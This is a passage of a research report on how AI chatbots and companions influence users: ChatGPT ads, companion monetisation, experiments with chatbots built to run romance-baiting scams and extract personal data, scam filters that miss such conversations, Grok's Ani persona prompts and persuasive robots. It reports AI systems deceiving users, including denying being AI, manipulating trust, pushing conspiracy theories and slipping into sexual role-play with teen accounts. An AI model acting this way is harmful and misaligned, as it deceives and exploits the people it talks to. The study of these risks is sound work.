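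These shoppers spent more than would be expected if sales depended on trust. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the products the chatbots showed them. Amazon's search favours best sellers, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. A shopper who distrusts a chatbot may still choose from the products it lists. The chatbots' wording may also have contributed. When one participant was looking for a black T-shirt, a chatbot suggested paying more for quality and added, "Trust me, it might save you in the long run!"

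The experiment shows that a chatbot can raise spending without first winning more trust than a search page. The researchers did not vary trust, so they can't rule out that it affects spending. The chatbots may have gained sales by showing more expensive brands and lost a few through distrust, in which case a trusted chatbot would have sold more. People's reports of trust may also poorly reflect how much they rely on advice. Customer ratings are a rough measure of quality, since buyers probably judge a cheap T-shirt against other cheap T-shirts.

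For a companion app, the result suggests that the operator can profit from recommendations before the user bonds with the agent. The bond may matter more for bringing the user back every evening, which gives the agent many more chances to recommend something.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026 with some American users of ChatGPT's free tier and Go, its cheapest paid tier. In an example from Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), an advertisement for grocery delivery follows an answer about recipes. By the end of August, the advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the business reached 89 countries and had served over 100,000 advertisers. More than 1.2 billion people were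 using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes a range of designs, from separate advertising blocks to commercial content hidden in the reply, and places OpenAI's at the obvious end. If the promise holds, these advertisements are much more like the placements in the bookshop experiment, which had little effect, than like the persuasive chatbots. Salvi said in Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything* that such a promise is hard to trust unless advertisements are structurally separated from answers and outside auditors can inspect the model.

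The separation protects the answer but doesn't keep the conversation away from the advertising system. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains, a second language model reads the chat and nominates advertisements to match. How much it may read depends on the user's settings. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, finds two kinds of advertising in OpenAI's privacy policy for the EU:

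- Personalised advertisements draw on account data and earlier chats, and require the user's consent.
- Generic advertisements use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. They rest on OpenAI's "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent.

This probably explains why *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that past chats and memories play no part in choosing ads, which is true of the generic kind. But if a user complained of sleeplessness at 10:30 p.m., the generic system would still have both a topic and a time.

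Some limits on advertising in ChatGPT have already changed. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) lists four changes to the rules between March and August. People can avoid ads by paying for a higher tier or accepting fewer free messages a day. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit of 91 simulated accounts, in which accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to see ads.

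In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This suggests customers will stay, but it is little evidence about how much the chatbot influences them, since shoppers in Zac and Gal's study trusted their chatbots less and spent more.

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, a newer format that comes closer to the persuasive chatbots. Someone who clicks on an advertisement can talk to an agent sponsored by the business. The user can know who is paying, as in the labelled version of the bookshop, but the bookshop and index-fund results suggest that knowing who is paying may not protect her much.

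Microsoft, Google and Amazon show advertisements in their AI products, according to an essay on Schneier on Security. Tang and Shin report that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose what they see on Facebook and Instagram. The chatbot then need not recommend anything, because the advertisement appears elsewhere, where the user may not connect it with what she said.

### Companion apps sell the companion

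Companion apps mainly sell more of the relationship, through subscriptions, extra messages, virtual gifts and romantic or sexual content. For example, the woman in Chen and Hiniker's study whose AI boyfriend kept blocking her was paying for extra messages. A later section examines Grok's Ani, whose affection score unlocks content.

A "Sponsored" label would do little here, because users already know that the app sells its own subscription. They are less likely to know whether the software chose an affectionate or wounded message because they had reached the limit of the free version. Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice about T-shirts can also look at other T-shirts, but a user attached to a particular companion can't get that companion from another app.

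For this reason a bond probably matters more to selling a subscription than to selling a book. The evidence is indirect, because the warm chatbots in the four-week trial made people want more AI companionship, but the researchers did not ask anyone to pay for it. Salvi and colleagues cite orders that the US Federal Trade Commission issued in 2025, which required companies offering AI companions to report on their advertising, safety and handling of data. The Commission uses such orders to gather information, and they do not mean that a company has broken the law.

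### The missing experiment

Youngme Moon's 1998 experiment, in which a program that disclosed more about itself also sold more, is still among the closest evidence on whether a relationship with software increases sales. In a modern test, half the participants would spend a month with an agent designed to form a bond, and the other half with an impersonal one. Everyone would then shop with their agent, using real money. In each group, the agent would promote sponsored products to half the participants and give neutral advice to the rest.

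Both agents should have the same information about their users. Otherwise, if the bonded agent sold more, the experiment could not show whether the cause was users' affection for it or its use of extra information to tailor its pitch.

The effect of a bond could be modest and still be worth a great deal to an operator. Suppose that an impersonal agent's discreet promotion leads 38 per cent of people to choose a sponsored product, close to the 40.7 per cent in the bookshop, and that a bond raises this to 44 per cent. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

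n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 is for the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 is for 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. This gives 7.84 × 0.482 / 0.0036, or about 1,050 people per arm. If 11 per cent dropped out, as in the four-week trial, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,180 people per arm and 4,700 in total, more than twice as many as that trial had.

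Choosing the sponsored products at random would keep the required number of participants from growing further. If one product in five is sponsored and the neutral agent doesn't know which, people using that agent will choose a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time on average, whether or not they feel a bond. Researchers could then answer the main question by comparing the two promoting agents, and use the neutral arms to test whether a bond changes total spending or satisfaction. Without random selection, they would also have to estimate the neutral rates and compare one difference with another. If those rates were around 25 per cent, they would need nearly 1,900 people per arm.

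A month may also be too short for strong bonds to form. Warm and cold chatbots produced about the same number of goodbyes in the four-week trial, so a null result in this experiment could mean that the bonds were too weak. Researchers could recruit people who already have companions and randomly assign either their own companion or an unfamiliar chatbot to make the recommendation. This would test much stronger bonds, though only among people who had sought them out, and it would need a chatbot operator's cooperation. The study should include both an ordinary product and another month of access to the companion, since a bond might help sell the access far more than the product.

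## Experiments with chatbots that exploit trust on purpose

The chatbots that sold books and T-shirts promoted real products, which some customers would have chosen anyway. A hostile operator wants things that people would refuse to give if they understood the request, such as their savings or personal details that a thief could use to impersonate them.

Two teams have built chatbots for an imaginary operator who exploits users' trust, and tested them on volunteers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) imitated the early stages of a romance fraud over a week, using an AI that remembered earlier conversations and sometimes wrote first. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that drew out personal details in a single session. Both teams used only text, so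 they did not test the effects of voices, faces or bodies.

### What romance-baiting involves

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia. Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. At one operation in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the about 300 staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. Senior staff then took over to ask for money.

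All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. The experiment tested whether AI could do the work that occupies most of the staff.

### A week with two new friends

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22. For seven days, each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least fifteen minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners moved from light conversation to more personal subjects and kept the friendship platonic. Halfway through the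 week, the AI pretended to be ill, which won it some sympathy. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fraudulent investment platform.

Participants had agreed to join a study of how people form relationships online and to let the researchers record their chats. They did not know that one of their chat partners was an AI, which denied being one if asked. An ethics board approved the deception because it judged that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging and that telling people beforehand would have defeated the purpose. The team screened volunteers for severe distress, reviewed the chats twice a day, and explained everything at the end, when participants could have their data deleted. The team recorded no harm to anyone, but one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", which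 suggests that some people became attached within a week.

Before they learned about the AI, participants rated how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004), felt connection (p = 0.020) and an overall average (p = 0.007). It also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online conversation (p = 0.085), but those differences were not statistically significant. With a strict correction for five comparisons, the difference in felt connection would not be significant either.

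When asked, 46 per cent of participants installed the app the AI recommended and 18 per cent installed the one the human recommended.

### How much 22 people can show

The paper gives these results only as percentages. The counts that fit best are 10 and 4 people out of 22. For samples this small, a suitable 95 per cent confidence interval is Wilson's:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

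Here p is the share who installed the app, n is 22 and z is 1.96.

| Partner | Installed the app (inferred count) | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 of 22 | 45.5% | 26.9 to 65.3 |
| Human | 4 of 22 | 18.2% | 7.3 to 38.5 |

The overlap between the intervals does not settle whether the AI did better, because the same people dealt with both partners. The comparison depends on those who complied with one partner and refused the other. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people complied only with the AI and nobody only with the human. An exact test for paired data (McNemar's) then gives p = 0.03, and the difference in compliance rates has an approximate interval of 9 to 46 percentage points. If nobody installed both apps, ten people complied only with the AI and four only with the human, which gives p = 0.18 and an interval of −4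 to 59 points. The paper describes the AI's compliance rate as significantly higher but does not report a test or how many people installed both apps.

Ten people dropped out, which matters in so small a study. They cited lack of time or interest, so the 22 who stayed may have enjoyed the chats more than most. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the rates of agreement would have been 31 and 12.5 per cent.

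A larger sample would not fix the comparison's other weaknesses. The AI recommended a productivity app, after preparing for this two days earlier by mentioning a friend's project, while the human recommended a puzzle game. Participants also had far more contact with the AI, typically sending it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. The human partners were novices, whereas real fraudsters have months of practice and, in the compounds, face violence if they miss their quotas.

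The share who installed the AI's app is also a poor predictor of how many people would hand over money, as Gressel and colleagues accept. Installing a free app takes almost no effort, and both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the request had a university's reputation behind it. The experiment shows fairly well that an AI could keep up a friendship for a week and earn at least as much trust as a briefly trained person, but the evidence that this trust made people more obedient is weak.

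After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, and the AI had indeed talked several participants out of their doubts. But some may have half known they were talking to an AI and liked it anyway. If so, the result is more relevant to companion apps, whose users know they are talking to software, than the study's use of deception would suggest.

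Asking the chatbot whether it was an AI offered no protection. The team gave the same human persona to three commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and put the question to each one 100 times. None of the answers disclosed that the model was an AI. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Why message filters miss the fraud

Gressel and colleagues tested three automatic filters that developers can use to detect harmful content in messages. They ran the filters on 250 romance-baiting conversations invented by GPT-4.1, each covering a week and ending before any demand for money. Experts on these scams checked 40 per cent of the conversations. The filters read one message at a time, and a single alert was enough to flag the whole conversation.

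| Filter | Tax scams flagged | Shopping scams flagged | Romance-baiting flagged | Romance-baiting flagged for a valid reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Perspective (Google) | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |

OpenAI's filter classed a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Both this filter and Google's mainly detect abusive language, so their failure was predictable. Llama Guard's result is more informative because the filter caught most scams that used threats or payment disputes but none that used friendship.

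The filter's failure is understandable, because real friends also ask each other how they slept, compliment each other, talk about bereavements and mention investments that did well. These messages are part of a fraud because the sender's life story is invented and the friendship exists to set up a later request, but neither fact appears in any one message.

A single message can reveal little about whether its sender is a fraudster. Suppose, for illustration, that one new online acquaintance in 1,000 is a fraudster, and that fraudsters send a certain kind of attentive message 1.25 times as often as real friends do. One such message raises the chance of fraud from 0.1 per cent to 0.125 per cent, which is too little for a sensible filter to act on. Thirty of them, if each were independent evidence, would multiply the odds by 1.25³⁰, or about 800, and raise the chance to 45 per cent. Real messages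 overlap in what they reveal, so the evidence would build up more slowly, but a filter that assesses each message separately never accumulates any. It also ignores the order of events, although an investment tip is more suspicious from an admirer of six weeks who always has a reason not to meet than from a brother-in-law.

Software that follows the whole conversation is better at detecting scams. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary and rereads the exchange more often as signs of a scam accumulate. On a mixed set of 278 conversations, it caught 126 of 128 scams. The part that follows the conversation caught 94 of these, and the part that checks single messages caught the other 32. The detector also flagged all 83 conversations in a set of real romance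 frauds, half of them by the sixth message, although the typical conversation ran to 469 messages.

The difficulty is avoiding false alarms. The romance collection contains no innocent conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored just as well on it. In the mixed set, the detector wrongly flagged 4 of 150 innocent conversations, or 2.7 per cent. If one conversation in 1,000 were a scam, 100,000 conversations would yield about 98 correct warnings and 2,700 mistaken ones. The innocent conversations were mostly short, everyday dialogues. A better test would use real courtships between people who met online, which may look much the same as a fraud after six messages. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that, in real scams, language models with no training for the task were much worse than purpose-trained classifiers at recognising when a scam was nearing its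 end.

### Chatbots built to collect personal details

Zhan and colleagues had a much larger sample and assigned people at random. Each of their 502 participants talked to one of twelve chatbots, which combined four strategies with three open-weight models. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers told them only that the study was about their experience of it. Afterwards, the researchers told participants the real purpose and let them withdraw their data. All conversations stayed on the university's own computers.

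Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, such as age, hobbies, health and income. The last column of the table covers 40 people who said they had given false details and whom the researchers could show had done so, usually by checking their answers against the recruitment company's records.

| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Details obtained | Confirmed false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
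| Benign | Chatted normally and rarely asked for details | Fewest | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal information | Most | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped first, then asked | Most | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Sympathised and shared stories as well as helping, then asked | In between | 4 |

The differences in how much people disclosed were all significant except the one between the direct and user-benefit chatbots. *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), King's College London's announcement of the study, reports that malicious chatbots obtained up to 12.5 times more information, and calls the reciprocal strategy the most effective. The multiple is large partly because most people told the benign chatbot almost nothing. Blunt questions obtained more information than the reciprocal strategy, whose advantage was that people seldom lied to the chatbot and hardly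 noticed what it was doing. They saw it as less of a privacy risk than the other two malicious chatbots, and trusted it about as much as the benign one.

That probably suits a thief better. A long list of details is less useful if many are false, and a person who feels interrogated may leave, complain or warn others.

### A conversation against a form

The team also gave 50 new people an ordinary form that invited them to share details in return for a more personal chat. Only 12 of them (24 per cent) filled in anything. Three completed every field, and all three gave false information. Of the 43 people who talked to the reciprocal chatbot on the largest model, 40 (93 per cent) disclosed something, as did 39 of 40 (97.5 per cent) with the user-benefit version. The Wilson intervals are 14 to 37 per cent for the form and 81 to 98 per cent for the reciprocal chatbot.

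Sample size is therefore not a problem, but the comparison is uneven in other ways. People saw the form once and could click a button to continue without answering, whereas the chatbot kept asking, so someone who ignored one question might answer the next. The researchers also recruited the form group separately and compared it with the two most successful chatbots. Sympathy can't explain the gap, because the user-benefit chatbot did at least as well without expressing any. The more likely cause is the courtesy that also makes it awkward to leave a companion app that has just asked a question.

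### Why sympathy seemed less intrusive

All three malicious chatbots asked for personal information about equally often, so asking less does not explain why the reciprocal one seemed discreet. Participants' comments suggest that its questions fitted the conversation better. When one participant who wanted advice about changing jobs told the user-benefit chatbot about awkward colleagues, it asked for the participant's name and age. The reciprocal chatbot tended to respond to the worry before asking a related question, which makes a personal question seem like interest and answering it seem like part of getting help.

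People showed discomfort with the questions in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit chatbot. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few people found its stories about other people's experiences artificial.

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, interviewed 21 Americans who had found ordinary chatbots empathetic. Most thought that an AI could neither share their feelings nor care about them, but its detailed understanding and useful answers still led them to reveal very sensitive information.

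A chatbot that adapts to the person may be even more effective. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 84 people in which an adaptive chatbot obtained the specific information it targeted in 73.3 per cent of cases on average. Users did not notice the manipulation and rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy.

### Rapport, reciprocity, then a request

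Romance-baiting and the reciprocal chatbot follow the same sequence. The agent first gives its target something pleasant, such as attention, sympathy or personal information about itself. People generally feel that they should return a favour or share something personal in return, as they did with the self-disclosing program in Youngme Moon's 1998 experiment. The agent then makes its request as the next step in a friendly exchange, so refusing would mean treating a friend with suspicion.

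Neither experiment isolates these steps. The AI and human partners on WhatsApp differed in too many ways, and the reciprocal chatbot combined empathy, stories, reassurance and promises of confidentiality, any of which might have accounted for most of its effect. The direct chatbot's success also shows that an operator can obtain plenty of information without rapport. Rapport seems to make people less wary, so that they answer truthfully and don't see the question as a risk.

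That would also explain why the sequence suits fraud better than ordinary selling. Zac and Gal's shoppers spent more with chatbots they distrusted, but they could see the clothes and knew the price. A victim of romance-baiting has almost no way to judge the investment except by the word of the person recommending it.

Both experiments are clearly manipulation under most of the accounts that led to different conclusions about the sleep course, because the operator hid its purpose and the chatbot showed concern for the person whether or not the request was good for them.

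### When a trusted companion changes hands

In both experiments the chatbot worked against the user from its first message and had to build trust from nothing. A legitimate companion might instead come under someone else's control after the user has enjoyed its company for two years. No experiment has tested this, but the differences suggest that some of the usual defences would fail.

Much depends on what changes hands:

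- Someone who gets into a user's account can read her conversations, and may be able to impersonate her or blackmail her, but can't necessarily decide what the companion writes.
- Someone who obtains a copy of its memory, whether by theft or through a sale of companion chats, can use it to make a stranger sound uncannily understanding. The stranger still has to make contact and be believed.
- A new operator, or an attacker who takes technical control of the agent, gets the memory and also the companion's name, manner and place in her evening. There is no stranger for her to be suspicious of.

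With the third kind of access, the companion has already built rapport and reciprocity with the user, so the operator would only have to make the request. The operator would not need to coax out personal details because the user has already shared them, probably truthfully, with a companion she liked. She knows the companion is an AI but doesn't know who now controls it.

A scam detector would also have trouble. It looks for signs such as a dubious identity or a suspiciously fast courtship, but the previous two years of conversations would contain no deception. Only the request would seem unusual, and perhaps not even that if the companion had always recommended things.

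Some differences favour the user. She may notice a change of manner, as Replika users did when updates altered their companions' personalities. Unlike a syndicate using someone else's photograph, a company that sells an app has a public name and assets it could lose in court. But a new owner need not be a criminal. It may just want more revenue than the old one did, and the user could not tell from the conversation that the advice she has learned to trust now serves a different purpose.

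## Grok's Ani and persuasive robots: what a voice, a face or a body adds

The chatbots in the fraud experiments won people's trust through text alone. Ani, a companion in the Grok app, also has a voice and an animated body. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Ani in July 2025 as a flirtatious, anime-style young woman. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* describes a moving avatar, a voice that displays emotion, and background jazz.

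Ani plays a romantic partner, and the app sends notifications that invite users back, so the product combines a bond, a body and some proactive contact. Reporters and product testers have described what Ani does, but they can't show which of these features affects users. Experiments on voices and robots can test the features separately, but all except one four-week trial were short and involved no bond.

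### What the affection score rewards

The app keeps an affection score, or relationship level, for each user and companion. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), the level rises when the user spends time talking to the companion and does things it "likes". The character behaves differently at higher levels. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes xAI's instructions for Ani to "go full Literotica", a reference to a website of erotic stories, after a certain amount of engagement. The app also counts streaks, which unlock clothing for the companion. A streak is normally a run of consecutive days that resets to zero when the user misses one.

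Ani's "affection" score mostly measures how much the user has used the app, though its name suggests that it tracks how Ani feels about the user. The app rewards that use with sexual content.

Ani's score resembles those in dating simulations, but a dating simulation usually ends when its story does, while a companion can go on indefinitely. In either case, a player who can see the rules can decide whether the reward is worth the time, which arguably makes the score persuasion rather than manipulation. Streaks add pressure to return. Someone who has talked to Ani for 20 days in a row and doesn't feel like it on the 21st must either talk anyway or lose the streak. This could bring back users who no longer enjoy the conversations, and Kirk and colleagues treated that combination of more wanting and less liking as a sign of dependency.

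### Instructions to be codependent

De Freitas's team and Chen and Hiniker had to guess at companies' intentions from what their AI companions wrote. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the instructions for Ani and several other personas, so there is less need to guess at xAI's intentions. According to MediaPost, the instructions made Ani "expressive", "codependent" and "always a little horny", and told it to "be explicit and initiate". MediaPost also describes the character as possessive.

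Somebody at xAI asked for Ani's clinginess, so it did not simply emerge from training on romantic fiction. We can't tell from the instructions how closely the model followed them, and some users presumably chose Ani because they enjoy a jealous character. But xAI also gave Ani a score that rises with use, so the company has a commercial as well as a dramatic reason to make the character jealous.

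For a separate persona, xAI told the model to play a "crazy conspiracist" who watches Infowars videos, spends a lot of time on the message board 4chan and sincerely believes what it says. The instructions end with the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." 404 Media reports that one persona had explicit instructions to convince users of conspiracy theories, including that a secret global cabal controls the world.

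People who pick a character like this probably expect nonsense, and its ranting may make it less believable than a calm assistant. The follow-up questions could still matter because they keep the user talking about the theory, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people more when they made more factual claims, true or false.

### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026. Its testers used free and paid accounts for fictional teenagers aged 13 to 17, some of whom lied about their age. The testers didn't use sophisticated tricks to get around Grok's safeguards.

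Grok's companions were possessive, compared themselves with the user's real friends and spoke with inappropriate authority about the user's life and decisions. Users received notifications inviting them to continue conversations, including sexual scenarios. Common Sense Media says Grok made false conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks and the moon landings sound plausible, in a tone implying that the user could trust only Grok.

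Users who gave an age under 18 could talk only to Good Rudi, a red panda companion. But in long conversations, Good Rudi began replying in the voices of the adult companions and let teenage accounts reach sexual role-play. A quick check of the app would have missed this fault, and a child who grows fond of the panda and talks to it for hours is more likely to encounter it than one who tries the app once.

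The assessment shows that these things happened, but doesn't report how often the companions behaved this way. It also concludes that the levels and streaks create dependency. That is a reasonable prediction from their design, but staff posing as teenagers can't measure whether real teenagers become dependent.

### Grok in 2026

There is little reliable information about how many people use Ani now. An anonymous blog post, *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026), reports that the companions reached Android phones in March with the affection system still in place. In June, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) reported an estimate that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Grok also generates images and video, so this estimate is weak evidence about use of the companions alone.

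The company, now named SpaceXAI, has since turned to agents with more initiative. Its *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes assistants that continue beyond a single session and start work without a prompt. These assistants do tasks such as drafting presentations and sorting receipts, and they don't flirt as Ani does. But the same company now has both a character designed for attachment and the software for an agent that acts without being asked.

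xAI went to some lengths to make its avatars lifelike. Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that Musk personally oversaw Ani's creation and that xAI required female employees to hand over recordings of their faces and voices for training. Some of the women objected, but the company treated it as a condition of the job. It evidently thought that a human face and voice were worth the trouble. The research on whether they change people's behaviour is much less clear.

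### Four weeks of text or voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of a voice. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with an emotionally neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Comparing the neutral voice with text shows what speech adds, and comparing it with the engaging voice shows what an expressive manner adds.

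The researchers measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of AI. They detected no significant effect of voice or conversation type on any of the four at the end of the study, although the treatments did change how both the software and the people behaved during conversations.

How small an effect could the trial have missed? If the three versions had equal numbers, each had n = 327 people. The smallest difference between two groups that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly

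d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

which comes to 2.8 × 0.078, or 0.22. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would make the trial somewhat more sensitive. It is therefore good evidence against a large average effect of voice, but a small one could have escaped it.

The trial could also have missed a large effect on a few people. If a voice made one user in 20 lonelier by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, average loneliness would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, far too little for the trial to detect. OpenAI's automated review of nearly 40 million conversations by ordinary ChatGPT users gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. It found that most people rarely looked for affection or emotional support, and that emotional connections mainly developed among a small group who used the voice feature heavily, according to The Decoder's *Advanced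 voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds*.

But those people had chosen to use voice. Someone who wants company may prefer to hear it speak, so the wish for a bond may lead people to use voice, rather than voice creating the bond. The trial avoids that problem by assigning voice at random. According to OpenAI's *Affective Use Study*, the researchers designed the trial to identify the causal effects of features such as a model's personality and its use of text or speech.

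The trial's two voices also belonged to a general assistant, which lacked Ani's face, sexual role-play and instructions to be codependent. The researchers did not instruct it to sell anything or change anyone's mind.

### Who talked longest

Time spent with the chatbot predicted outcomes better than voice did. People who chose to use it more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. People who trusted it more and found it socially attractive also reported more dependence and problematic use.

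Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use at random, so lonely people may have talked more. A longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and suggests that the influence runs in both directions. As Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, loneliness may have led people to chatbots for company, and that use may have made them lonelier. This study was also observational, but following the same people over time at least shows which change came first.

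A voice could do harm indirectly if it got people to talk for longer and the extra hours made them lonelier. After the four-week trial, the groups with a voice were not detectably worse off than the text group, which suggests that any such effect was not strong over that period.

For Ani, the worrying result about time matters more than the reassuring result about voice, because Ani's affection score rewards people for spending longer in the app, whatever they look at or listen to there.

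### Robots before language models

Researchers studied how a robot's physical body influences people long before robots could hold a conversation. In a 2011 experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, people worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video screen. They cooperated with simple requests in both cases, but when the robot indicated that they should throw some books in the bin, they were more likely to do it if the robot was in the room. The same robot made the same request both times, which makes this unusually clean evidence that physical presence adds influence.

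In 2019, researchers at Ghent University and the security company Kaspersky had a small social robot chat with people and ask for details that banks use in security questions, such as a date of birth or first car. It obtained about one detail a minute from all but one participant. This doesn't show that the robot's body helped, because Zhan and colleagues' text chatbot also collected many personal details by asking for them directly.

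*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises findings that a robot is more persuasive when it looks at people, gestures, moves its head, shows emotion on its face and varies its voice. It also helps if the robot smiles when someone does well and frowns when they don't. In a 2012 experiment by Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, body movements increased compliance more than changes in voice did.

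Most of these studies compared a lively robot with a stiff one. They suggest that moving well makes a robot more persuasive, but they don't show that a robot is more persuasive than a chatbot. The robots also followed scripts or had a hidden person controlling them (the "Wizard of Oz" method). This makes the comparison cleaner because everyone hears the same words. A language model adapts its words to each person, and its text may be persuasive enough that a body adds less.

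### A robot and a laptop ask for help

In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025), sixty people read a news story about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money troubles. Each then talked to either Pepper, a humanoid robot, or a voice chatbot on a laptop. Both ran on GPT-4o and opened the conversation by mentioning a fundraiser that needed people to stuff envelopes. Half of each group got an empathetic version and half a neutral one. Afterwards, people wrote down how many hours they would volunteer.

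| Agent | Empathetic tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3.4 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Voice chatbot | 4.6 hours | 3.0 hours |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The robot also did no better on trust, likeability or social presence (the feeling of being with someone).

The study had only 15 people in each cell of the table, too few to rule out an effect of having a body. On average the robot's groups offered 3.7 hours and the chatbot's 3.8. The published standard deviations give a 95 per cent interval for that difference from about 1.5 hours fewer with the robot to 1.3 hours more. A body might therefore have increased the offers by up to a third, or reduced them by more than that. The researchers would have needed about 480 people per agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-hour difference.

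The robot was also rather awkward to talk to. It beeped to show when people could speak, and they complained about its slow replies and repeated questions. A smoother robot might be more persuasive. On the other hand, people only promised on a questionnaire to stuff the envelopes, and fewer might have turned up to do it.

### Twenty-two changed decisions

*Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that records whether people change a decision, whereas many studies of persuasion ask people how persuasive an agent seemed. A participant first divides a fixed amount, such as 100 Swiss francs between three imaginary charities. The robot Pepper, running on a GPT-4 model, then argues for whichever option received the least. The participant can question it before dividing the amount again. Two other tasks involve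 lessons in a school timetable and ingredients in a meal.

The 12 people in a pilot followed 22 of Pepper's 36 suggestions, or 61 per cent. The option it argued for gained 32 per cent on average, but its requests were small. In the charity task it always asked for 10 francs more, so someone who had given their least favourite charity 20 francs would raise that amount by 50 per cent if they agreed. Participants showed no sign of having changed their broader attitudes to charity, education or nutrition.

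One participant followed all three suggestions and then told the interviewer that the robot wasn't persuasive at all. If this is common, asking people whether an agent influenced them will miss some of its influence. But the participant may simply have found it easier to give in than to argue with a robot that took three seconds to answer.

We can't tell from the pilot what the body contributed, because no participants received the same arguments from a screen or a person, or were simply given a second chance to think without hearing the arguments. Pepper wore a jacket and glasses in some sessions to look more professional, but with four people in each version, the results were too uneven to interpret. Most people liked its voice, and several said the gestures made it seem more human. When asked what would make it more persuasive, all 12 said it should know more about them.

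### What the agent knows

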